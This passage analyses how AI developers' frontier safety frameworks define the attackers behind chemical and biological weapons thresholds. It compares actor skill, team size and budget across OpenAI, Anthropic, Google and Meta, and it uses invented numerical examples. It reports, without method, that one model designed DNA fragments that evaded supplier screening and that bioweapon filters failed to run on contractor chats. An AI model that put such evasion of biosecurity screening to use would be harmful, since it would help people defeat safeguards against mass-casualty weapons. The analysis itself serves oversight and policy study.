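For GPT-6.2 Astra, Turner reports, OpenAI instead invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas from a version of the model without the usual refusals. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. However, OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialized knowledge. Because the experts were standing in for a novice, their conclusion is weak evidence of what they could have achieved by using their own knowledge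 and working with the model for months.

### Whether experts or novices pose more risk

One argument for focusing on experts is that they are closest to success, so even a weaker model may be able to supply the one step they are missing. Experts are also more likely to be able to make something new, and OpenAI expects society to have few safeguards against a novel agent of the most dangerous class.

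One argument for focusing on novices is that there are so many of them. Another, from OpenAI's 2023 comment, is that experts have reputations to lose. This probably deters some experts, but one who had already decided to attack could use their reputation to obtain materials without arousing suspicion.

What models can currently do is another reason to focus on novices. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in June 2025 that models could not yet create completely unknown biological threats and that the company was more worried about copies of existing ones, Fortune reported.

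An example with invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are 10 million novices with a basic relevant background and 10,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group attempts an attack each year. Novices would then make ten attempts a year, and experts would make one a century. Suppose also that a model raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points in both groups, and that a successful novice kills 1,000 people with a known agent while a successful expert kills 1 million with a novel one.

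added deaths per year = attempts per year × uplift × deaths per successful attack

novices: 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200

experts: 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200

The results are equal because novices are a thousand times as numerous and the experts' weapon is a thousand times as deadly. Experts would pose the greater risk if the model helped them more than it helped novices, or if they were more likely to attempt an attack. Novices would pose the greater risk if even experts with the model could not make novel agents. The proportion of each group that would attempt an attack is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and testing a model cannot measure it.

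The argument from numbers also depends on what share of novices a model enables, and OpenAI's High threshold does not specify this share. At 0.01 percent, the low figure that ailabwatch considers, the model would enable 1,000 people in this example, one-tenth the number of experts.

OpenAI's current framework reflects both arguments by setting a threshold for each group, but neither threshold covers experts who want to make a known agent, or a new but less dangerous one. This gap matters less for now because a High rating brings safeguards that also apply to expert users. OpenAI adopted those safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without definitive evidence that it could help a novice, and EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 is also rated High. But OpenAI lists limiting higher capabilities to trusted users as an optional safeguard, for instance through identity checks and established customer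 relationships. Scientists with strong credentials would be among the people most likely to qualify.

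## State programs and expert-backed teams in Anthropic's upper threshold

OpenAI's upper-tier actor is an expert, while Anthropic's is an organized group. Anthropic first described this group in March 2025 and has changed the description twice since.

| Version | Actor | What the model must do | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" | Substantially uplift their ability to develop weapons | All four CBRN types |
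| 3.0 to 3.2 (February to April 2026) | Threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Chemical or biological, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | "a well-resourced team" | Let the team do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist | Novel chemical or biological, with potential consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 |

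In version 2.1, Anthropic gave three examples of substantial uplift to a state program: designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes" and dramatically reducing technical barriers. A model could therefore cross the threshold by speeding up work that the program would eventually have finished without it. The program had to be "moderately resourced", which presumably excluded the largest military powers, but Anthropic gave no budget or list of countries. Anthropic expected models that crossed the threshold to require a fourth level of safeguards, which it had not yet specified. The third level protected models against theft by non-state attackers.

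In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced state programs with threat actors in general, which still includes governments. Adding private groups made the threshold easier to reach, because a model could now cross it by helping either kind of actor. But Anthropic also dropped the example about acceleration and required a far more destructive weapon, which made the threshold harder to reach.

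Since May 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold has depended on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. To cross the threshold, a model would have to help a well-resourced team carry out the whole project, from designing and validating the agent to formulating and spreading it. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In its changelog, Anthropic explains that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

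### The team and the specialists in the footnotes

Four footnotes in version 3.4 make this threshold more specific. The first sets the severity at COVID-19 or worse. In the second, Anthropic assumes that the team would otherwise have only the best AI models of 2023. The third gives an example of a well-resourced team, a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from "top-tier international programs", and adds that Anthropic means teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. The fourth, on the number of specialists, reads in full "E.g., hundreds."

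The budget excludes both an attacker living on savings and a national program spending billions. The team's scientists have PhDs, so they have much more expertise than the STEM graduates in the lower threshold but much less than the specialist the team lacks. This makes experiments easier to design, because recent doctoral graduates are easier to recruit than people who match the phrase "expert-backed". Anthropic also changed "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced", which suggests a richer actor, but the earlier wordings gave no budget figure for comparison.

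The fewer specialists there are, the harder it is to recruit one. Suppose that 300 people in the world have the necessary skills and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to join a weapons project. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. If 10,000 people had the skills, at least one would almost certainly be willing. A team with access to a model that could do the specialist's work would not need to recruit one.

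"Hundreds" covers a wide range. On the same assumption, the chance is about 18 percent with 200 specialists and 59 percent with 900. Anthropic does not specify whether it means hundreds of leading people in one narrow field or in all the relevant fields together.

The footnotes also set no time limit. A team of recent PhDs might acquire the missing expertise over ten years without recruiting anyone, but might fail in six months even with a specialist on staff. The footnotes don't cover equipment either. A few million dollars could pay for an ordinary laboratory but perhaps not a high-containment one, and a team that already had access to a high-containment laboratory would have much more of its budget left.

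The footnote also doesn't say whether the "program" has state backing. It could belong to a government, a company or an extremist group, and a government could provide secure premises, legal cover and protection from the police. In the same policy's recommendations on automated research, Anthropic refers to users "backed by top-tier states". It does not use this phrase in the weapons threshold, which suggests that it has smaller states and private groups in mind there.

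### A faster team without its specialist

A hypothetical team with $5 million and six recent PhDs wants to develop a novel agent. Nobody on the team can judge which of many possible designs would work, and none of the few hundred people who can has agreed to join. A model halves the time the team spends reading, planning experiments and analyzing data, but it cannot supply that judgment.

Under version 2.1, the model probably crosses the threshold even though this team is private. The threshold is about what a model can do, and a state program with its own experts could use the same model. Halving the time spent on most of that program's work would count as substantial acceleration on any ordinary reading.

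The answer under version 3.0 is less certain. The model helps this team reach its obstacle sooner, but that does little to help it create a weapon. A similar team that had the specialist, however, would finish much earlier with the model, and most people would call that significant help. The model therefore probably crosses the threshold if the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Under version 3.3, the model does not cross the threshold because it has not substituted for anyone; the team still needs its specialist. The model could save a team with a specialist several years of work and still remain below the threshold.

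By contrast, if a model supplied the missing judgment only for agents about as damaging as COVID-19, it would cross the threshold under version 3.3 but not under version 3.0.

### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

This problem came up in practice with the Opus and Mythos models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to apply the new wording, which the company calls CB-2. It appeared on May 28, two days after the revision took effect. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview under version 3.1 and placed it below the threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting hypotheses. Anthropic thought the model gave limited help to actors who could not already develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might accelerate actors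 who could.

Anthropic repeated this conclusion for Opus 4.8 after running only automated tests, without any new trials involving people. Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two of the tests:

- It designed DNA fragments that evaded the screening used by DNA suppliers for seven of ten pathogens, compared with none for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks its grading script wrongly penalized Mythos Preview's approach.
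- Its predictions of how well RNA sequences would perform had a slightly higher correlation with the true results, 0.786 against 0.768. For the top sequences, which a designer would actually go on to make, its correlation was −0.029 against 0.214.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, questions Anthropic's decision to skip new human trials when the threshold had just changed. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Mythos Preview under a different test. But the weaknesses Anthropic found in that model, such as poor strategic judgment, are also reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist.

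The judgment was much closer for the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, covers two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of these safeguards removed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but "near the border". It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

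The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise in defending crops. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant pathologists, including two world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the pairs with microbiologists produced better plans than all three pairs with plant pathologists, in both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

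This exercise comes close to testing the new wording directly, since it compares ordinary PhDs who have the model with the kind of specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. But there were only six pairs, so generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and could still do so by luck if it gave specialists a modest advantage. No pair worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model helped the generalists, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field.

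In a separate trial, five teams worked on weapons scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all of their plans had critical gaps when scrutinized.

Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, proposed over-optimistic timelines and missed how errors build up over a long project. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a specialist, who is valuable largely for knowing which approach to try and when to abandon it.

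Another of Anthropic's reasons fits the threshold less well. The company said that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes substantial scientific expertise and skill with language models. This would be a serious obstacle for a novice, but the team in the footnote has recent PhDs and could use some of its millions in funding to hire someone skilled with models.

Anthropic's next general assessment, the August 2026 Risk Report, covered the period up to July 15. According to Webull, the company stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that this rating was very uncertain. The assessment also covered Model 2, an internal model that thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

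The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure disclosed in the same document. Between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but the lapse is relevant to the upper threshold because a well-resourced team could place one of its members among a company's contractors.

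*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1, a later model, to be below the threshold.

### What outside reviewers could check

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which also appears on the MCNAIR website, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold but is more critical of how Anthropic reached this conclusion. Most of Anthropic's case depends on the model failing to show strategic judgment and expert-level ideas in trials that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

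The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, the RNA task, understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit and a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A million tokens of Fable 5.1 cost $50, and the reviewers put the pay of comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. This matters especially for a threshold about a team with millions of dollars, because such a team could afford to run the model for far longer.

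The reviewers' main complaint is that Anthropic did not disclose any outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities, although it gave outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers had only the published evidence. They point to a SecureBio assessment of an earlier risk report as a model for what Anthropic could do. For a similar assessment, an outside assessor would need the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

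### Whether the threshold was clarified or raised

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the revision "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It argued that its past reasons for placing a model below the old threshold would also place that model below the new one. This may well be true, but it would also be true if the new threshold were higher. To show that the two thresholds are equivalent, Anthropic would have to argue that any model above the old one is also above the new one.

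Anthropic has a better argument in its record. When it assessed Mythos Preview under the old wording, it was uncertain whether the model would speed up existing experts, but still placed it below the threshold. Anthropic seems to have already been asking mainly whether a model gave people an ability they lacked. The old phrase "significantly help" was also very loose. A good research assistant significantly helps almost any team of scientists, and a threshold that every capable model crosses would not identify the most dangerous ones. The new wording gives testers a specific comparison, as the rice exercise shows.

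But Anthropic intended the threshold differently in March 2025, when it explicitly listed acceleration as a way to cross it. Anthropic has also used the term "clarifying" loosely before. In its update log, it describes version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds needed stronger safeguards, although that version added the state-program threshold.

*Construct validity* concludes that Anthropic raised its threshold, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and a weakening of the policy. The blogger also objects to the assumption that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that counts. If lack of money, lack of time or repeated failure is stopping a team that already has its specialist, a model could remove that obstacle without crossing the threshold.

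"Strictly harder" is a slight overstatement, because Anthropic lowered the required severity from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. A model that could replace a specialist only for weapons at the lower end of that range would cross the new threshold but not the old one. For Anthropic's current models, though, this change matters much less than the requirement to replace a specialist. In the executive summary of its June system card, Anthropic wrote that an unguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Apart from the severity of the weapon, this is almost exactly what the previous wording described. The revision therefore raised the threshold for the kind of model that Anthropic released two weeks later, and may have determined whether that model crossed it. Anthropic does not link the revision to Mythos 5, and the timing alone does not prove a connection.

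Anthropic responded to the risk by giving Fable 5 new filters that pass requests for advanced biological research to a weaker model, and it planned to give vetted users access to the full capabilities. This resembles its plan for a model above the threshold, which is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. thezvi expects AI companies to respond this way when a model is plainly risky but technically below a threshold, but would prefer that they honor thresholds as written.

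The classification made a larger difference to security. For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends a safety case that covers theft by well-funded, well-staffed attackers. It kept its existing third-level security for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the biological capabilities of the model without its safeguards. Anthropic did not think states were prioritizing this, and it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. But if it had placed Mythos 5 above the threshold, it would have had great difficulty making the recommended safety case.

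## Google's change from skill to resources

Google describes the actor in its CBRN thresholds by resources alone and gives no budget, whereas Anthropic's well-resourced team has both scientific training and a budget. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had one biological threshold for a non-expert and another for an expert. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both with a single threshold that covered all four kinds of weapon and described a low-resourced actor. Seven months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) widened the description to include medium resources. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) kept that wording and added a second, lower level.

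| Version and level | Actor | Help from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Critical Capability Level (February 2025) | "a low-resourced actor" | Significant assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| 3.0 and 3.1, Critical Capability Level (September 2025 and April 2026) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
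| 3.1, Tracked Capability Level (April 2026) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" |

Google said it had updated its threat models for version 2.0. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Neither statement explains why Google replaced skill with resources.

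Adding medium-resourced actors should have made the threshold easier to cross, because a model could now cross it by helping more kinds of people. But Google also replaced version 2.0's requirement that a model raise the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Since version 3.0, a model has had to add expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. A model could greatly increase people's ability but add little expected harm if almost none of them would attempt an attack.

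OpenAI and Anthropic leave open whether a model must enable every member of the group or only some. Google can avoid this question by adding up the expected harm across the whole group. A model that enabled one person in a hundred might cross the threshold if those people were dangerous enough.

The new wording may have affected a real assessment. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for CBRN, an early warning set slightly before the capability level itself, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached that level too. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the updated framework, which Google considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously weaker, as it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning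 and about as well on virology troubleshooting. But Google had also seen early results from a laboratory trial by then, so the new wording may not have been decisive.

### Looking for a definition of "resourced"

The glossary Google added to its framework in April 2026 explains terms such as "safety case" and "alert threshold" but has no entry for "resourced", "actor" or "reference scenarios". The Gemini 3 Pro report repeats the phrase "low to medium resourced" in its conclusions without specifying an amount of money, a number of people or a length of time.

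According to the report, Google wrote open-ended test questions that covered "different threat actor profiles, resource levels, equipment used, and harm intended". Google therefore seems to treat resource levels as separate from an actor's profile and equipment, which suggests that "resources" means mainly money, and perhaps staff. It is still unclear how Google would classify a graduate student who has $3,000 in savings and free use of a university laboratory worth millions.

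The reference scenarios could settle such cases, because a scenario could easily specify the actor's budget, the number of people involved, the agent and the equipment. Google identified the scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment, and it estimates the harm each could cause to decide which to prioritize. Experts then work through a scenario stage by stage and try to get help from the model that goes beyond a short summary of what the internet provides.

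Google does not publish the scenarios in its framework or in the Gemini 3 Pro report, so the phrase "in reference scenarios" makes the threshold more definite for Google's testers but less definite for everyone else. Two outside experts could agree about everything Gemini can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, because one imagines one person with $2,000 and the other imagines a group with $500,000. Google could also make the threshold easier or harder to cross by changing the scenarios, without changing the framework's text, and it says it will keep looking for additional scenarios.

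Google has a good reason to keep most of this material private, since a realistic attack plan divided into stages would be useful to an attacker. Publishing the actor's budget, however, would not help anyone plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the budgets used in an evaluation where participants drew up attack plans for invented attackers. The lone attacker in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios had $7,500, and the black-market smuggler in the nuclear scenario had $75,000. The tenfold difference shows that whether a budget is low or high depends on the weapon, but Google uses a single phrase for all four kinds.

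### The same actor at a lower level of harm

Google introduced the Tracked Capability Level to catch risks that appear before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. For CBRN, the two levels differ only in the severity of the harm.

Google's two levels are therefore easier to compare than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If a model crosses Google's lower level but not the higher one, the reason should be the scale of the harm. However, "low to medium" covers a wide range of actors, and those who matter most may still differ between the levels. Suppose $5,000 is enough for an attack that kills 20 people, but killing thousands takes $400,000. The lower level would then mostly concern poorer actors and the higher level richer ones, even though both levels describe the actors in the same words.

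Google does not specify where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff welcomes the new level but asks Google to explain this difference. Version 2.0 at least referred to a mass casualty event, and OpenAI gives a rough figure for severe harm.

Before its release, a model at either level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Google must also write a safety case for a model at the Critical Capability Level, but not for one at the tracked level. A safety case is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google recommends a specific grade of security against theft for its critical CBRN level and none for the tracked one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the two levels separately.

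### How RAND grades a thief

Google is much more specific about people who might steal a model than about people who might use one to build a weapon. For thieves, it relies on a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. The figures below come from the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

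| Category | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Existing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major |
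| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades |

RAND grades operations rather than organizations, so a skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-priority attack, even if it could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cared about. Each category also includes everything the categories below it can do. RAND had to combine funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale, though these do not always rise together. It acknowledges this limitation and advises readers to find the category that best fits the attacker they are worried about.

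OC3 is the most mixed category. It covers both ten professionals with $1 million and a disgruntled employee who has very little money but already has access to the organization's systems. RAND grouped them because robust defenses against either require a similar investment.

RAND's scale is also imprecise in places. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that RAND defines the attackers quantitatively, but that the matching security levels require a system only to "likely" thwart them, without giving a probability. A security team could still plan a realistic exercise from the description of OC3, whereas a biologist testing Google's CBRN threshold would have only the words "low to medium resourced" to work from.

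Part of the explanation is that digital break-ins are common and attacks with CBRN weapons are rare. RAND interviewed 32 experts and looked for real examples of each method of theft. Google says its estimates of CBRN harm are highly uncertain because historical data is lacking. But a developer does not need historical data to choose a budget for an imagined attacker, publish it and change it later.

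*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) already uses RAND's scale to describe people who misuse a model. It models several kinds of AI-assisted cybercrime and assigns each criminal a category from OC1 to OC3. The scale transfers easily because stealing a model and attacking a company's website require similar skills. Adapting it to weapon makers would mean replacing security expertise with expertise in biology or chemistry, and hacking infrastructure with laboratory access. A resulting category might describe three people with biology degrees who have six months, $50,000 and occasional use of a teaching laboratory.

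### What the comparison with OC3 implies

In version 2.0, Google recommended security at roughly the second of RAND's five levels, which should stop most OC2 attacks. It explained that low-resourced actors were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft. When Google added medium-resourced actors in version 3.0, it made the explanation more specific, writing that the actors likely to get the most CBRN uplift were unlikely to pose such a threat "at the level of RAND OC3 groups".

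This is the closest Google comes to a numerical limit on its actor. If these people cannot mount an OC3 operation, they presumably lack the ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million that one requires. OC2 stops at one person with $10,000, so the top of Google's range would lie somewhere in the hundredfold gap between $10,000 and $1 million.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) divides the money available to attackers into five tiers, calling $1,000 to $50,000 "low" and $50,000 to $1 million "moderate". On that scale, "low to medium resourced" would end at $1 million, which is also RAND's figure for OC3. The match is weak evidence about what Google meant, because Zhang drew on RAND's categories and Google does not use Zhang's.

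The limit is also loose, because OC3 requires money, staff, time and infrastructure together, and a group that lacks any one of them falls short. A group with $2 million, four chemists and no hackers would struggle to steal a model, so Google's statement would be true of it, but few people would call its resources low or medium. The comparison therefore shows that the actors are bad at stealing models, but not how much they can spend on a weapon.

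Google refers to the actors who would get the most uplift, who may be only some of those the threshold covers, and calls a substantial threat from them "unlikely". It also makes the comparison to justify a level of security, not to define the threshold. The comparison cannot apply to insiders, because a Google engineer with $5,000 in savings and access to the model would count as OC3 under RAND's definition despite having few resources by ordinary standards.

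If Google did intend OC3 as a ceiling, its thresholds have a gap above it. RAND lists "well-resourced terrorist organizations" among the OC3 attackers, and Google has had no CBRN threshold for a richer or more expert group since it removed experts from its thresholds in 2025. A model that helped only such a group would cross neither of Google's current levels. Anthropic's upper threshold covers a team of this kind.

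In version 3.1, Google kept the comparison with OC3 but raised the recommended security to what it calls level 2+. The new level adds protection against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", many of whom would be OC3 attackers. This seems inconsistent at first, because Google still thinks the people it worries about could not steal the model at that level.

The two positions are compatible if the thief and the weapon maker are different people. A criminal syndicate could steal the model and sell it or post it online, and someone with a few thousand dollars could then use it without safeguards. Running a stolen model is cheap compared with stealing it. In 2024, RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Google also warns that a leak could be highly damaging because defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build. The right level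 of security therefore depends on the most capable thief who might pass the model on, and has little to do with the weapon maker's resources.

### When money can replace skill

The main argument for defining actors by their resources is that money can buy much of what they lack. A rich person with no scientific training can hire scientists, pay for courses and order equipment. Version 1.0 of Google's framework did not make clear whether a non-expert who employed three people with doctorates still counted as a non-expert. A definition based on resources avoids this problem because it depends on what the actor can afford.

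Defining actors by their resources also fits the way a model helps them. If a model does work that would otherwise have required a consultant, it has the same effect as a larger budget. A tester can then ask how much an actor would have had to spend to get the same help elsewhere, which is easier to answer than how much of an education the model has replaced.

But money can't fully replace skill, especially in a weapons program. A scientist offered the job might refuse it or go to the police. Zhang cites research that identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programs. Someone who can buy a fermenter in a week may still need years to develop the judgment to use it well.

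Describing actors only by resources also groups very different people together. The table shows how three hypothetical actors who want to make a biological weapon would be classified if "resources" means money.

| Actor | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist with a PhD and $8,000 | Expert | Covered | Covered |
| History graduate with $500,000 | Non-expert | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
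| Six microbiologists with PhDs and $3 million | Experts | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Under version 1.0, the virologist and the history graduate belonged to separate thresholds, hers for a novel threat and his for a known one. Google's current wording puts them in the same group, although they need different things from a model. She needs equipment and materials, which a chatbot cannot supply, and perhaps help with work outside her specialty. He can buy the equipment but needs to learn almost everything else. Google's wording leaves open whether "resources" includes expertise, as it does on RAND's scale. If so, the virologist might instead count as medium-resourced or even well-resourced.

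Google's evidence suggests that skill matters. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help, and sometimes made them do worse. Both groups could have had the same amount of money. The laboratory trial that Google considered, run by Panoplia Laboratories, also measured help to novices, and it used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google used these results about people grouped by skill to reach a conclusion about people grouped by resources. To connect the two, it would have to say how skilled its low to medium resourced actors are.

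Zhang avoids the problem by grading knowledge and money separately, along with technical ability, organization, infrastructure and time. These grades can describe a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money but a lot of relevant knowledge and patience. Zhang also criticizes developers who use labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. Google could adopt part of this approach without rewriting its threshold. It could publish the budget, training and laboratory access of the actor in each reference scenario and keep the rest secret.

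## Individuals, small teams and groups

A useful published reference scenario would also have to specify how many people the actor includes. Google's phrase "low to medium resourced actors" covers both one person with $5,000 and eight people sharing that amount. Other frameworks, including Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026), are only slightly clearer.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | Number of people |
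|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold | "individuals or groups" | One or more, with no upper limit |
| Anthropic, safeguards for that threshold | "individual users and relatively small teams" | One or more, up to an unspecified limit |
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with" a basic background | Probably one |
| OpenAI, Critical | "an expert" | One |
| Google, both levels | "low to medium resourced actors" | Unspecified |
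| Meta, less skilled actors | "small cells" | A few |

None of these texts gives a headcount. Anthropic's figure of "hundreds" refers to the specialists whom the well-resourced team it describes cannot recruit, not to the team's members. Google refers to RAND's OC3 category, which has ten people, but only to describe thieves. The wordings Zhang collected from twelve developers in April 2026 come no closer to a number than singular nouns such as "an individual".

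Anthropic's threshold covers groups of any size, but the safety argument Anthropic recommends covers only "relatively small" teams. Suppose a model significantly helped a group of forty chemistry graduates but was of little use to smaller groups. The model would cross the threshold, but a developer could make the recommended argument without considering that group, since forty people are hardly a small team. Anthropic also leaves open whether everyone in a group must have a basic technical background, so it is unclear whether four graduates working with a virologist would count.

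OpenAI's "novice" actors could be working together or separately, though "anyone" suggests one person at a time. The singular "an expert" matters more because, read literally, it excludes a model that could enable three experts with complementary specialties working together but none of them alone. OpenAI does name a group in its document for regulators, where the middle tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's High threshold but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations".

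Meta's five chemical and biological threat scenarios all involve groups, from small cells to "a group with extensive resources", and Meta has no scenario about a person acting alone.

### Five graduates and four skills

A group has several advantages over an individual with the same education. Its members can pool different skills, divide the work, catch each other's mistakes and keep going when one attempt fails. An invented example shows how much pooling skills alone could matter.

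Suppose a task needs four skills, that 20 percent of science graduates have each skill, and that having one doesn't affect a graduate's chance of having another.

one graduate has all four skills: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

at least one of five graduates has a given skill: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.672

five graduates have all four skills between them: 0.672⁴ ≈ 0.20, or 20 percent

Even without help from a model, the team is more than a hundred times as likely as the individual to have the necessary skills. Anthropic's phrase "individuals or groups" covers both. Some of the difference comes from counting more people. If the five graduates worked separately, the chance that at least one of them had all four skills would be about 0.8 percent, compared with a 20 percent chance that they have all four between them when they work together.

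The next table adds a model that fully supplies one or three of the skills to anyone who uses it.

| People | No model | Model supplies one skill | Model supplies three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| 12 | 75% | 81% | 93% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The weaker model helps the lone graduate more than the team of five in relative terms, but less in absolute terms. The graduate becomes five times as likely to have everything she needs, a gain of less than one percentage point, while the team becomes about one and a half times as likely, a gain of ten points. "Significantly help" could refer to either measure. The group of thirty gains almost nothing because it already had the skills, so including larger groups in a threshold does not necessarily make the threshold easier to cross.

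The stronger model gives one graduate the same 20 percent chance that five had without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this kind of change, in which malicious individuals become able to do work that once required specialized knowledge and resources.

The size of the actor also affects what a test can detect. If a developer gave the weaker model to 50 graduates working alone, it should expect fewer than one of them to have all the skills. It might then conclude that the model was harmless, even though the same model would have given teams of five a substantial advantage.

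### What the independence assumption hides

Real skills tend to cluster. Someone who can grow cells has probably also learned to keep equipment sterile and record their work carefully. In the extreme case, the same 20 percent of graduates would have all four skills and everyone else would have none. A lone graduate would then have a 20 percent chance of success and a team of five a 67 percent chance, so the team's advantage would shrink from more than a hundredfold to about threefold.

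Specialization has the opposite effect. If nobody had more than one of the four skills, a lone graduate could never do the task, but a random team of five would still have all four skills about 12 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the five are strangers picked at random. Friends from the same course are likely to have the same strengths and gaps, and five people with identical skills are no better equipped than one. A leader who can choose recruits for what they know would do much better than 20 percent. The word "group" covers both cases, so even with an exact headcount, readers could tell little about a group's abilities without some description of how its members differ.

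A team with the skills for every stage can also fail in moving from one stage to the next. If four people each understand one stage, for instance, the person responsible for one may not realize that the next requires a purer product.

### Recruitment and secrecy

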